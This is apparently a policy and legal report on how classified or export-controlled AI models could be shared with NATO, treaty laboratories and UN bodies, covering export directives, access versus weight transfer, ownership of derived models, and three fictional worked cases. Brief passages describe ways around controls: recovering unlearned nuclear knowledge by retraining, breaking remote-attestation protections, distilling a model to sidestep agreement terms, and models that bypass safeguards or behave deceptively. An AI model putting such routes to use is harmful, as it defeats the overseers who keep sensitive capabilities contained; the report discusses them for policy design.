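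2. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground matches the stated fear, but the letter's scope is broader. A Chinese agency could reach a model through a front company in another country, so some control outside China makes sense. A license for every Canadian accountant who uses the model is much harder to justify. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

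The first ground isn't tied to particular countries, but it requires the model to be a "technology". The Act defines this as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter didn't identify such an item. A court might accept that Mythos is information for producing hacking software. Naming the item would be harder for a general model that people mostly use to write and program.

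### Is remote use an export?

Anthropic's customers had only hosted access to the models, and for years BIS had advised that this kind of service was not an export.

BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power wasn't subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider also didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 BIS added that foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's servers don't receive a deemed export of the customers' data by doing so, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reached the same result for people who use software on an American server without downloading it, even if they work for a foreign government. On that reasoning, a NATO command could use a model hosted in the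 United States without anyone needing a license.

These opinions give less protection than they seem to. In 2009 BIS considered customers who ran programs on their own data, and it warned that a provider still needs a license if it knows its service will directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programs. In 2014 BIS acknowledged that "there may be export of technology" even though there was no export of software. A language model can produce technology in this sense, for instance by explaining how to make a controlled machine tool. BIS could therefore plausibly require a license for some answers, but this argument wouldn't justify requiring one when a foreigner asks the model to correct a letter.

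The opinions also don't bind the State Department, so an organization that wanted remote use of a model trained on ITAR technical data couldn't rely on them. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) noted that Commerce was then the only one of the three export control agencies to have formally addressed cloud computing.

Critics of the June letter also pointed to a bill in Congress. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled item if its use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. This is good evidence against the letter, because the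 bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. It is not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it sued in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). No judge ruled on the argument, so the next company to receive such a letter would have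 to argue it from the start.

### Commerce's policy since July

The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips destined for a data center anywhere in the world if that center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a loophole in the limits on shipping chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) considers it a significant exception to the 2009 advice and doubts that BIS clearly has the authority to issue it. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National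 Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

The rule covers chips, so a foreign organization that only uses a hosted model doesn't need a license under it. But it could affect a joint project that runs its own computers. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, unless the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. A treaty laboratory based in Geneva couldn't use that exception to open a data center in Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only certain preapproved parties are exempt. A project that rented out spare capacity would also have to check whether its customers had Chinese parent companies.

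For models, the main risk remains another private letter, which the White House's June 2 order on voluntary testing doesn't rule out. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a control in a holding category of its list, with technical limits that apply to every developer.

### How allies reacted

Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to develop its own AI. The European Commission was more accommodating. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on July 1 that the Commission looked forward to further talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos. In the meantime, the Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Regnier added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

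Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having controls imposed on them. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the AI company Cohere, said governments had concluded that they would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit if governments did this, but a government that had just lost access without warning would naturally reach that conclusion.

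*America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column from the American outlet Blaze Media, proposed privileged access for NATO members and several Asian and Pacific partners that meet strong security standards. It also argued for stricter rules for transferring model weights than for ordinary use of a monitored service.

An international organization is in a weaker position than its members. If a NATO command planned an operation around a hosted model, it could lose access to the model partway through because of a letter to the American supplier. NATO wouldn't be a party to the letter and might not be allowed to read it.

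### The exception for NATO and other governments

The EAR already allow exports to some official users without individual licenses. Under License Exception GOV, in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the rules for international bodies differ greatly depending on who their members are and what they do.

| Receiver | What may go without an individual license | Main limit |
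|---|---|---|
| NATO agency | All items for its official use, with listed exclusions | Excludes cybersecurity items, some encryption items and the Very Sensitive List |
| Civil organization made up only of "cooperating governments" | Much the same as for one of those governments | A single member from outside the group disqualifies it |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Goods and software for nuclear safeguards | Doesn't mention technology |
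| Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Goods and software for inspections, and related technology | The organization must keep "effective control" of the items it receives |
| International organization in a US government program | Items that an American agency or its contractor sends for the program | The program must be authorized by law and under the President's control |

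The exception could cover an AI model for NATO, because "all items" includes software and technology and none of the exclusions mentions AI. The exclusion for cybersecurity items poses the most difficulty. BIS wrote that category mainly for software that creates, delivers or controls hacking tools. A general model that is good at finding flaws probably falls outside it, but one designed to break into networks might not. The exception might therefore not cover the model that NATO's cyber defenders most want for testing their networks. A separate exception covers some exports of cybersecurity items, so a company would need to check that too.

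The cooperating governments are a listed group of countries plus Singapore and Taiwan. The European Space Agency is the regulation's example of an organization that can qualify. The UN and the World Bank can't, because some of their members are outside the group. A civilian AI laboratory would therefore have strong reason to check the list before admitting a new member. A military laboratory wouldn't count as a civil organization, so it would need another route.

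The route through a US government program is open to the widest range of organizations. An American agency can send the item itself, or its contractor can send it under a contract and a written authorization that names the items, the users and any restrictions. The contractor can't use this route for items under chemical or biological weapons controls, but the text has no equivalent ban on cybersecurity items. For example, the Pentagon could pay a company to deliver a model to an existing joint program, but it couldn't use this route just to deliver a model for a private sale.

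The exception might be unavailable when an organization most needed it. Section 744.22, one of the two grounds for the June letter, appears to allow only the parts of GOV that cover American government personnel and agencies. If a similar letter were issued, a company probably couldn't use the NATO paragraph to keep supplying the alliance, though an American agency might still be able to send the model for an official program.

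### Licensing an organization with staff from many countries

Read literally, the June 12 letter would have barred almost everyone at NATO headquarters except the Americans. The June 26 letter is a better pattern because it exempted each named organization together with its foreign employees, so Anthropic didn't need separate permission for each nationality.

A license for NATO should define users by their job and by who supervises them. Officers on loan from their governments fill many posts in NATO's commands, and contractors run some of its computers, so a license that covered "employees" would leave the supplier to guess which of these people it included.

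The EAR base nationality on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR include every citizenship the person holds or has held. An engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the EAR but also Iranian under the ITAR. A joint laboratory might therefore be able to give her a commercial model but not a version trained on missile data.

The exceptions for international inspectors show how to avoid requiring a separate license for each person. American companies may discuss controlled technology with the foreign members of an OPCW inspection team at a site. For some upgraded computers, the regulations deny access, including remote use, only to nationals of countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism. An AI license could similarly cover a whole organization, exclude a few nationalities and require a record of who used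 the model.

The license would also have to name the places where the model may be kept. Moving a licensed model's weights from Belgium to a NATO command in Italy would be a reexport. If the command gave a copy to the Italian defense ministry, the ministry would be a new user. An organization with many sites should ask at the start for a license that covers all of them, including its backup data center.

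An export license is harder to enforce against an international organization than against a company. When American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore business suspected of diverting chips to China, they checked its premises alongside local police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An international organization usually has legal immunity, and NATO's property and archives are protected from searches. The Commerce Department would probably ask the organization to accept inspections as a condition of the license. Without that condition, the department could punish only the American supplier, which might have no way of knowing what the organization had done with the model.

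## Choosing between handing over weights and giving access

A state that shares a classified AI model with an international organization has less need to police the organization if it never holds the model's weights. At a minimum, the state can share test results. It can also let the organization use the model on the state's own servers, install the model at a guarded site abroad that the state still controls, or hand over the weights. The table compares these options.

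| Form | What the giver discloses | Approvals it needs | What receivers can do | Can the giver stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | The findings, and whatever they reveal about the tests | Release of the document, with its originator's consent | Plan defenses and decide which models to trust | No, but the results go out of date |
| Hosted access | The answers | Release of the kinds of answers users will get | Use the model for the tasks the host allows | Yes, at once |
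| Sealed site under the giver's control | The answers | The same as for hosted access, plus the host's agreement and authority to move the model abroad | Use the model on local data, even if the link to the giver fails | Usually, unless someone seizes the computers |
| Weights handed over | Everything anyone could extract from the model | Release of the whole model, with every originator's consent | Run, copy, alter and retrain the model without the giver's knowledge | No, though the giver can withhold updates |

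The first form and the last three also require a security agreement if the receiver will see anything classified. An unclassified commercial model needs none of these approvals, but its weights may need an export license. Remote use generally hasn't needed a license, with the disputed letter to Anthropic as the exception.

Test results can be more secret than the model they describe. During a US government test, Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to Stanciuc. A list of those flaws would help an attacker, so officials would be reluctant to release it. But a short paper on what kinds of flaws the model finds, and how quickly, would help NATO's cyber defenders and be much easier to approve.

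With hosted access, the legal question is what the answers contain, because showing a NATO officer a secret answer is a release, just as handing over a secret document would be. Nobody can read every answer in advance, so an official would have to approve a range of answers and rely on filters and user accounts to keep the model within it. This is easier for a model that only identifies ships from sonar than for one that answers questions on any subject.

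The Atomic Energy Act could create a legal problem even earlier, because its limits on Formerly Restricted Data apply to making the data available as well as to sending it. A hosted model trained on such data arguably makes it available as soon as foreign users can log in, even if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

Hosted access also exposes the organization's secrets to the giver. To get help with a NATO Secret plan, a user must enter parts of it into a computer that the giver controls. If a company runs the computer, its staff and data center need approval to handle NATO material. The giver can also learn much about the organization's worries by reading the logs.

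A sealed site puts the weights abroad without giving them to the host. American forces already keep custody of the US nuclear bombs stored at European bases. A server room at a NATO headquarters could work similarly, with Americans controlling the computers and NATO staff using terminals outside. The model's answers would still count as releases, but the weights probably wouldn't, as long as no foreign official could read or copy them.

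Guards wouldn't be enough if the host government decided to take the site. The giver could encrypt the weights and set the computers to decrypt them only after receiving a new authorization from home each month. Commercial suppliers already offer part of this protection. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini models running on Google-managed hardware connected to a customer's own network. It cites remote attestation as a way to protect the weights while the model runs. The chip reports what software the computer has loaded, and a key server releases the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. Researchers have broken protections of this kind several times, sometimes by attaching equipment to the computer's memory, and a host government could do the same.

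Handing over the weights requires the broadest approval, because the receiver can remove the filters and train the model further. American officials would also have to decide whether the model is "critical program information", the Pentagon's term for capabilities whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's definition mentions software algorithms. A handover makes most sense for a small, single-purpose model that has to work without a reliable connection. A frigate hunting a submarine, for example, can't wait for a remote server to respond, and a stolen sonar model would do much less harm than a stolen general-purpose one.

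### What NATO has now

NATO now has hosted access to some of OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity models. OpenAI announced this on November 17, 2026, at a NATO technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's networks, provides the models to NATO's core institutions. NATO gets this access through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, who use it to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes.

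NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. At that peak, the average is about 115,000 tokens a second. The count includes both the text users send and the answers they get, and an AI agent searching a program for flaws may reread the same code many times. The figure therefore indicates heavy use, but it is a poor measure of how much useful work the models did.

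It is unclear whether any of this work takes place on classified networks, but the best evidence suggests that it doesn't. According to a Wall Street Journal report from March, relayed by Yim (2026) in *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI was looking at putting its technology on all of NATO's classified networks. A spokeswoman later said that he had misspoken and that the opportunity was for NATO's "unclassified networks". The November announcement refers only to "Allied networks", which could mean either.

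Staff can also help protect a classified network without connecting a model to it, for example by asking the model to check an unclassified copy of software the network uses. NATO's policy keeps Secret work out of commercial clouds, so if Daybreak runs on OpenAI's ordinary servers, staff shouldn't be giving it anything Secret.

Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies had agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon doesn't necessarily hold the weights. Under its February deal with OpenAI, the company supplies its models only through the cloud and involves employees with security clearances, according to Techzine. A government can therefore do secret work with a model that a company still controls, provided the company's computers and staff meet the government's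 security standards.

Access to a model, without its weights, seems to be enough for finding software flaws. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) describes a review in which two EU cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, used models from several companies, including OpenAI, to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers of the software assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 percent as real. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of a widely used brand of network equipment.

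The NATO arrangement is much weaker evidence about transfer. OpenAI is selling a service, so the US government may not have released any classified information. NATO hasn't had to show that it could protect the weights of an advanced model, and it has no assurance that another export directive wouldn't cut off its access. Dylan Browne, the NCIA's general manager, said the agency would use what it learned to compare competing products and make purchasing decisions. NATO can change suppliers, which gives it some protection, but less if the best suppliers are all American.

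Heavy use also makes it harder to keep access from turning into a transfer. If only one percent of 300 billion tokens a month were answers worth keeping, that would be three billion tokens, plenty for training a small specialized model. A contract can forbid training on the answers, and a host can watch for suspicious patterns of questions. But a customer that legitimately sends millions of questions about software flaws would look much like one collecting training data.

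NATO is also getting something close to a sealed site. Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* reports that the disconnected cloud system NATO bought from Google in 2025 includes Gemini. The system serves a center in Bydgoszcz, Poland, with up to 74 NATO and Ukrainian staff. Other foreign customers for such systems include several Singapore government agencies, which SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists among the early users of Gemini on customers' own premises.

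Unlike at an American-run site, however, NATO is in charge of the Google Cloud system. Google could stop sending updates, but it presumably couldn't switch off a disconnected copy remotely. A government that wanted to keep control of a secret model would need its own staff at the site, or hardware that stopped working without regular authorization, which would have to be delivered somehow, such as by courier.

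### Agreements for secret research

Buying a service doesn't give NATO a say in how the model develops. States that want to build a model together need a research agreement, which American defense officials can make under two main statutes. Section 2350a of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers cooperative research and development agreements. Section 2767 of title 22, part of the law on arms exports, covers cooperative projects.

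| | Cooperative research agreement (10 U.S.C. 2350a) | Cooperative project (22 U.S.C. 2767) |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | NATO and its bodies, NATO members, major non-NATO allies, other friendly countries, and the EU | NATO, its members, and other friendly countries |
| Subject | New conventional defense equipment, or changes to existing equipment for American needs | Research, testing, joint production or purchase of defense articles |
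| Costs | Equitable shares, or unequal ones if a senior official finds strategic value in them | Equitable shares of both costs and results |
| Notice to Congress | A report and a 30-day wait, only for "other friendly" countries | A detailed certification at least 30 days before signature |

Neither statute authorizes the release of classified information, so officials still need permission under the National Disclosure Policy before they negotiate. But the agreement can provide the joint purpose that helps justify releasing research information.

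Section 2350a requires the Secretary of Defense, or one of three senior deputies, to find that the project will use emerging technology to improve conventional defense. A model that detects drones would qualify, but one for planning nuclear strikes wouldn't. A laboratory that studied AI safety in general would have trouble describing its work as defense equipment. In 2022 Congress added the EU, including the European Commission and its suborganizations, to the list of partners. The list doesn't include the UN or a new laboratory created by treaty, although the United States could sign with the laboratory's member states individually if they qualified.

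The rule on costs suits AI fairly well because it counts contributions other than cash. Norway could offer sonar recordings, and Canada could offer time in a data center. But a model is hard to price. The United States might value its weights at the billion dollars it spent on training, while its partners might point out that another copy costs almost nothing. The parties should agree on a valuation method before anyone submits a bill.

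Another rule could make a joint laboratory harder to run. The United States can't use money made available for these projects to buy equipment or services from a foreign government, research organization or other foreign entity. It therefore couldn't use that money to pay a French company to label data, even one that offered the best price. France would have to pay for that work as part of its own share.

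A cooperative project under section 2767 takes more work at the start. The President must send Congress a certification that describes the project, estimates each participant's contribution, and names the likely main contractors if officials know them. The certification must also estimate the quantity of defense articles the project will produce, which makes little sense for a file that the partners can copy at will. In return, sales and exports to NATO countries as part of the project don't require the usual separate arms-sale notices to Congress. That could save months if the project released a new model several times a year.

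### How a NATO missile program shares information

The Evolved SeaSparrow Missile, which warships fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, is a useful example of joint secret research. A NATO project office manages it for a group of countries that includes Australia, which isn't a NATO member. The agreement for developing the Block 2 version has about nine pages on the disclosure and use of information, far more than on security or on sales and transfers. It also has separate sections on visits, audits, withdrawal and countries that join later.

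Australia can't join NATO's 1997 security agreement, so a program like this has to fit NATO's rules together with national ones. It does so through a program security instruction, a manual on how every participant and contractor must mark, send and store secrets and what they must do if one goes missing. MISWG (1989), a group of mainly Western governments that works on arms-industry security, wrote a standard format for this manual in programs outside NATO, to reconcile differences between national policies. It advised special care when a program combined national and NATO procedures. An AI project would need the same kind of manual, with added rules on who may copy weights and which computers may run them.

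Defense agreements of this type usually divide information according to when it came into existence. "Background" is what a participant had already or developed outside the program. "Foreground" is what the program produces. The usual rules are roughly these:

- A participant decides under its own disclosure policy whether to provide background. It keeps its rights, and the others may use the information only for the purposes the agreement allows.
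- Participants share foreground with one another and may use it for their own defense without paying again.
- A participant needs the others' consent to sell or transfer foreground to a third party. It needs the original owner's consent for background.

Suppose Norway brought an existing rocket motor design to a missile program. The design would remain Norwegian background, and the results of the program's test firings would be foreground. If Canada wanted to sell the finished missile to Brazil, it would need the other participants' consent for the foreground and Norway's for the motor design. Getting consent can be slow, but everyone knows whom to ask because engineers can usually trace each part of the missile to the country that supplied it.

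Ownership of foreground varies. *Security Provision to be Included in Programme Security Instructions* (2009), a European guidance document, treats classified foreground as the property of all the participants and notes that security instructions normally require written consent from all of them before release to a third state. American agreements often leave ownership with the government or contractor that did the work and give the other participants broad rights to use it. The difference matters little while a program is running smoothly, but it would matter more if one participant left and claimed part of the result.

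### Who owns a model that the project trains

Suppose the United States brings a Secret language model to a joint project and Norway brings NATO Secret sonar recordings. Engineers from five countries then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the recordings. The project produced the new weights, so under the usual definition they are foreground. But nearly all of the model's abilities came from the American original. If the partners can use foreground freely for their own defense, the United States has in effect given each of them its model.

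The engineers could avoid much of this problem by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the original model behaves. The original would remain American background, and the adapter would be foreground that every partner could keep. However, the adapter would work only with the original model, so a partner that lost access to that model couldn't use its adapter. The partners might reasonably ask the United States to promise access for as long as they need the adapter.

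Distillation is harder for the usual rules to handle. A smaller model trained on the American model's answers contains none of the original's weights, so it looks even more clearly like foreground, yet it may perform the task the partners care about almost as well as the original. A partner could therefore turn another country's background into shared property while following the literal terms of the agreement.

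The agreement should define a derived model as any model trained from a contributed model's weights or answers. It could set a separate rule for each kind of derived model. For instance, all partners might freely use a small sonar model distilled from an American model, while a general-purpose copy would remain under American control. The partners should also record which answers went into each training run, because nobody can reliably determine this from the finished weights.

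If a company such as OpenAI or Google owns the base model, the US government can give the project only the rights that its own license allows. A license to use a model doesn't necessarily permit fine-tuning, and it may forbid training a competing model on the model's outputs. The government should negotiate these rights before it offers the model to its partners, including the right to keep using a fine-tuned version after the license expires.

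### What secrecy the new model inherits

A partner that owned an equal share of the model would still need the consent of every government whose secrets went into it before releasing it. The fine-tuned sonar model would normally be classified Secret, like its sources, and the United States and Norway could each effectively veto its release.

This rule would also cover an adapter. It might contain little of the American model, but it would have been trained on the Norwegian recordings, so Norway's secrecy requirements would still apply. Keeping the adapter separate would at least let the United States share its original model with others without asking Norway.

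Whether a distilled model is classified depends partly on the original model's answers used to train it. If those answers contained classified information, the smaller model restates that information in a new form and should inherit its classification. If all the answers were unclassified, the smaller model's status is less clear. The original might be secret because it plans cyberattacks unusually well, and a smaller model that had learned to do the same would reveal the secret even if no single answer did. Officials should treat such a model as classified until cleared testers have checked what it can do.

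Distillation could also make sharing easier. The giver could use its secret model to write unclassified training examples for a narrow task, such as reading maintenance records, and train a small model on them. If testing showed that the small model had learned nothing sensitive, the giver could release it widely without sharing the original. This might suit an organization whose members are cleared for different levels of classified information.

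The old rules on third-party sales also leave a gap for remote access, because they were written for missiles and documents, which a seller has to deliver. A partner that let an outside country query the joint model over a network might argue that it had sold and transferred nothing. The outside country would still benefit from all the partners' secrets, so the project agreement should require the same consent for giving a third party access as for sending it a copy.

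## Three transfers worked through

The three cases below are fictional. In each, a lawyer asks the same questions about the rules, approvals and agreements, then considers where the transfer would probably fail and how anyone would discover an unlawful one. The timetables are rough estimates based on how long comparable arms and nuclear cases have taken.

| Fictional case | Verdict | Estimated time | Step most likely to fail |
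|---|---|---|---|
| A: Private, unclassified cyber model for a NATO agency | Lawful now | Two to four months | Keeping Washington's informal approval |
| B: Government model trained on secret intelligence for a new treaty laboratory | Lawful after a new agreement | Two to three years | Consent from every agency whose reports are in the model |
| C: Model able to reproduce nuclear weapon designs for a UN-linked body | Impossible without Congress | Several years, if ever | The vote in Congress |

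### Case A: a commercial cyber model for a NATO agency

An American company has trained a model that finds flaws in software and suggests fixes. The company paid for the work itself, used no government data and hasn't applied for a patent. It now wants to install a copy on servers in Belgium run by the NCIA, NATO's network agency.

The classification rules don't apply, because the government neither owns nor controls the model. Without a patent application, there can be no secrecy order either. The company should check that the model can't readily explain how to build a nuclear weapon, but otherwise only the export rules matter. A general model that happens to be good at finding flaws probably needs no license. One designed to write and deliver working attacks might fall outside the license exception for NATO agencies, and the company would then need another exception or a license.

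If the sale needs a license, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, decides whether to grant it. Otherwise no official has to approve the sale, though the company would be wise to talk to the National Security Agency (NSA) first. The June 2026 executive order allows up to 30 days for voluntary government testing, down from 90 according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). NATO would have to wait for this testing to finish, and it might not be the next to get the model. The administration hasn't published its testing framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, says it's unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Because the framework is voluntary, it can't make the sale illegal, but a company that depends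 on official goodwill might still treat such a rule as binding.

The only agreement the company needs is a contract. It should bar the agency from passing the weights to member governments and settle who bears the loss if the US government later restricts the model. The company doesn't need a security agreement to deliver an unclassified model, though its engineers would need clearances to work on NATO's classified networks.

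Government testing might take two weeks to a month. According to De Mooy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout in 2026. A license could add up to three months, but the two sides could negotiate the contract in the meantime.

The sale is most likely to fail because of a private understanding between the company and the government. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, its letter limited one of them, Mythos 5, to approved US organizations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. If the fictional company had accepted similar terms, it would have to go back to the department before supplying NATO, even though no published rule prohibited the sale. The department could also send an is-informed letter after delivery. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes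 to comply with the one it received in June. Such a letter couldn't erase the copy in Belgium, but it could stop the company from updating or repairing it.

If the company skipped a license it needed, officials might well learn of the sale from a press release, because suppliers like to announce NATO contracts. A rival or a former employee could also report it, and companies often disclose their own export violations to seek a lower penalty. The department could fine the company but couldn't search NATO's servers.

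### Case B: an intelligence model for a new treaty laboratory

The Defense Department owns a model that it trained on Secret intelligence, including intercepted messages, reports on satellite images and some British files. The model contains no nuclear weapons information. Ten NATO states, including the United States, have founded a laboratory with Japan under a treaty that is in force. The US government wants to give the laboratory the model's weights so that the members can develop the model together.

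The model has the same classification as its sources, so the ordinary rules for secret information apply. The National Disclosure Policy, NDP-1, covers the military intelligence, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for the rest. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the restriction on giving intelligence to the UN applies. The President could personally order the release, but the laboratory would still need secure computers, and Britain would still have to consent.

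A new organization has no eligibility level under NDP-1, so the National Disclosure Policy Committee, or the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, would have to grant an exception. Every American intelligence agency whose reports went into the model must also agree, and Britain must consent in writing. Officials need this authority before they offer the model to the laboratory because of the rule against false impressions.

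NATO's 1997 security agreement wouldn't cover the laboratory, because Japan can't join it. Agreements between pairs of the laboratory's eleven members wouldn't be enough either, because even if all 55 pairs had one, none would bind the laboratory itself. The laboratory therefore needs a security agreement in its own name, followed by a technical arrangement and an inspection.

The members also need a research agreement that settles who may copy the weights and who owns any model derived from them. The United States would sign it with the member governments, including Japan, which qualifies as a major non-NATO ally.

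| Step | Estimated time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to negotiate, and an exception from the disclosure committee | 3 to 12 months | At once |
| Consent from the intelligence agencies and Britain | 3 to 9 months | At once |
| Security agreement and technical arrangement | 9 to 18 months | After officials have authority to negotiate |
| Clearances, secure computers and inspection | 12 to 24 months | During the negotiations |

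The fastest combination takes about 15 months and the slowest three years. Two years or more is likely, because eleven governments have to agree on the text and clear their own staff. The model would be old by then, so the Pentagon should ask for an exception that covers a continuing project and its later versions. Hosted access wouldn't avoid the wait, because the laboratory would also need a security agreement to receive secret answers.

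The transfer is most likely to fail because an intelligence agency withholds consent. An agency that intercepts messages would worry that the model could reveal whose messages the agency can read, and it might gain little from the laboratory's success. The Pentagon can't overrule the agency. The practical remedy is to retrain the model without that agency's reports, which would be expensive and might make the model worse.

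Suppose an impatient official sent the weights before the agreements were ready. The first person to notice might be an analyst who recognized material from a report in an answer from the laboratory's model. Agencies could improve their chances of detecting the transfer by putting a few invented details into the training data, such as a ship that doesn't exist. If the ship appeared in the model's answers, the model had almost certainly learned from that data or from another model trained on it. The detail wouldn't identify who sent the weights, but access logs might. The official could face prosecution, and the United States would have to ask the laboratory to delete its copies and trust that it had.

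### Case C: a nuclear-capable model for a UN-linked body

A US nuclear weapons laboratory has trained a model on warhead design files, and the model can reproduce parts of them on request. A body linked to the United Nations that assesses the risks of advanced AI asks for a copy so that its experts can study what such a model can do.

The weights are almost certainly Restricted Data, and a UN body isn't a regional defense organization, so section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act bars it from receiving them. Neither the disclosure committee nor the President alone can approve the transfer.

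Congress could amend section 144 to include the UN body, but the administration would still have to negotiate an agreement for cooperation. Alternatively, the Senate or both houses could approve an international arrangement that explicitly requires the transfer.

Like American law, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an obstacle. In it, the United States promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons to make them. Many of the UN body's staff would come from such states, and a model that explains warhead design would help those states considerably. Even if Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act, the United States would still be bound by its promise to the treaty's other parties.

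Any timetable is speculative. Congress took eight years, from 1946 to 1954, to let NATO receive even limited data for military planning. A UN body would have less support in Congress than NATO had then, so the vote would probably fail.

The weapons laboratory might discover an unlawful transfer when it audited its copies of the model. The transfer might also be discovered at the UN body, where anyone with access could ask the model about warheads. But few of the body's staff could tell a real secret design from a plausible mistake, and those who could would mostly come from other nuclear-armed states. A foreign weapons program might therefore recognize the secret before the United States knew it had leaked. American investigators couldn't search UN premises to recover the copy.

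### Removing the nuclear knowledge

If the weapons laboratory removed the nuclear knowledge from the model, the answer could change, depending on the method. A filter wouldn't be enough, because the UN body could remove it. Engineers can train a finished model to stop giving certain answers, a technique called unlearning. But researchers have often recovered the missing knowledge with a little further training, which anyone who holds the weights can do. Officials should therefore treat an unlearned model as Restricted Data unless strong tests show otherwise.

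The safest method is to train a new model without the warhead files. The Act would then probably not apply to the new weights. If the model could still produce a warhead design from public physics, its legal status would be unsettled, and a cautious official would refuse to send it.

The Energy Department would have to certify the result, because it decides what counts as Restricted Data and its laboratories employ the weapon designers. If a company owned the model, the Energy Secretary could also subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs, as Zhang and Henderson point out.

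The Act has no procedure for certifying a model, but a bill in Congress could supply some of the expertise. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI Nuclear Security* (2026) that the national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively. Deseret News (2026) reports that the aim is to test models before their public release. The same tests would be useful before a transfer abroad, though passing them wouldn't authorize the transfer.

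Nobody could honestly certify that a model's billions of weights retain no trace of a secret. A more credible certificate would describe how hard testers had tried to extract one. For example, it might state that a team of weapon designers had spent six weeks on the model, with its filters off and permission to retrain it, and had recovered no Restricted Data. The UN body would have to trust this claim, because the test records could themselves be Restricted Data.

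With a good certificate, Case C would become much more like Case B. The body would need a security agreement for any other secrets in the model, and the President's certification or waiver for any intelligence. If officials could declassify everything that remained, the transfer would be nearly as easy as Case A. But the cleaned model might be of little use to a body that wanted to study nuclear risks. An unclassified summary of the American tests could be more useful and would be far easier to approve.

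### What proposals for joint AI projects say about secrecy

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single world facility for advanced AI and a ban on large training runs everywhere else. The United States and China might champion the treaty, and every country could join. The facility would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate compartments and monitor their private lives. Scientists who revealed its secrets could go to prison. The facility would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. *Taking control* (2023) also called for clearances and an isolated network in its version of the plan.

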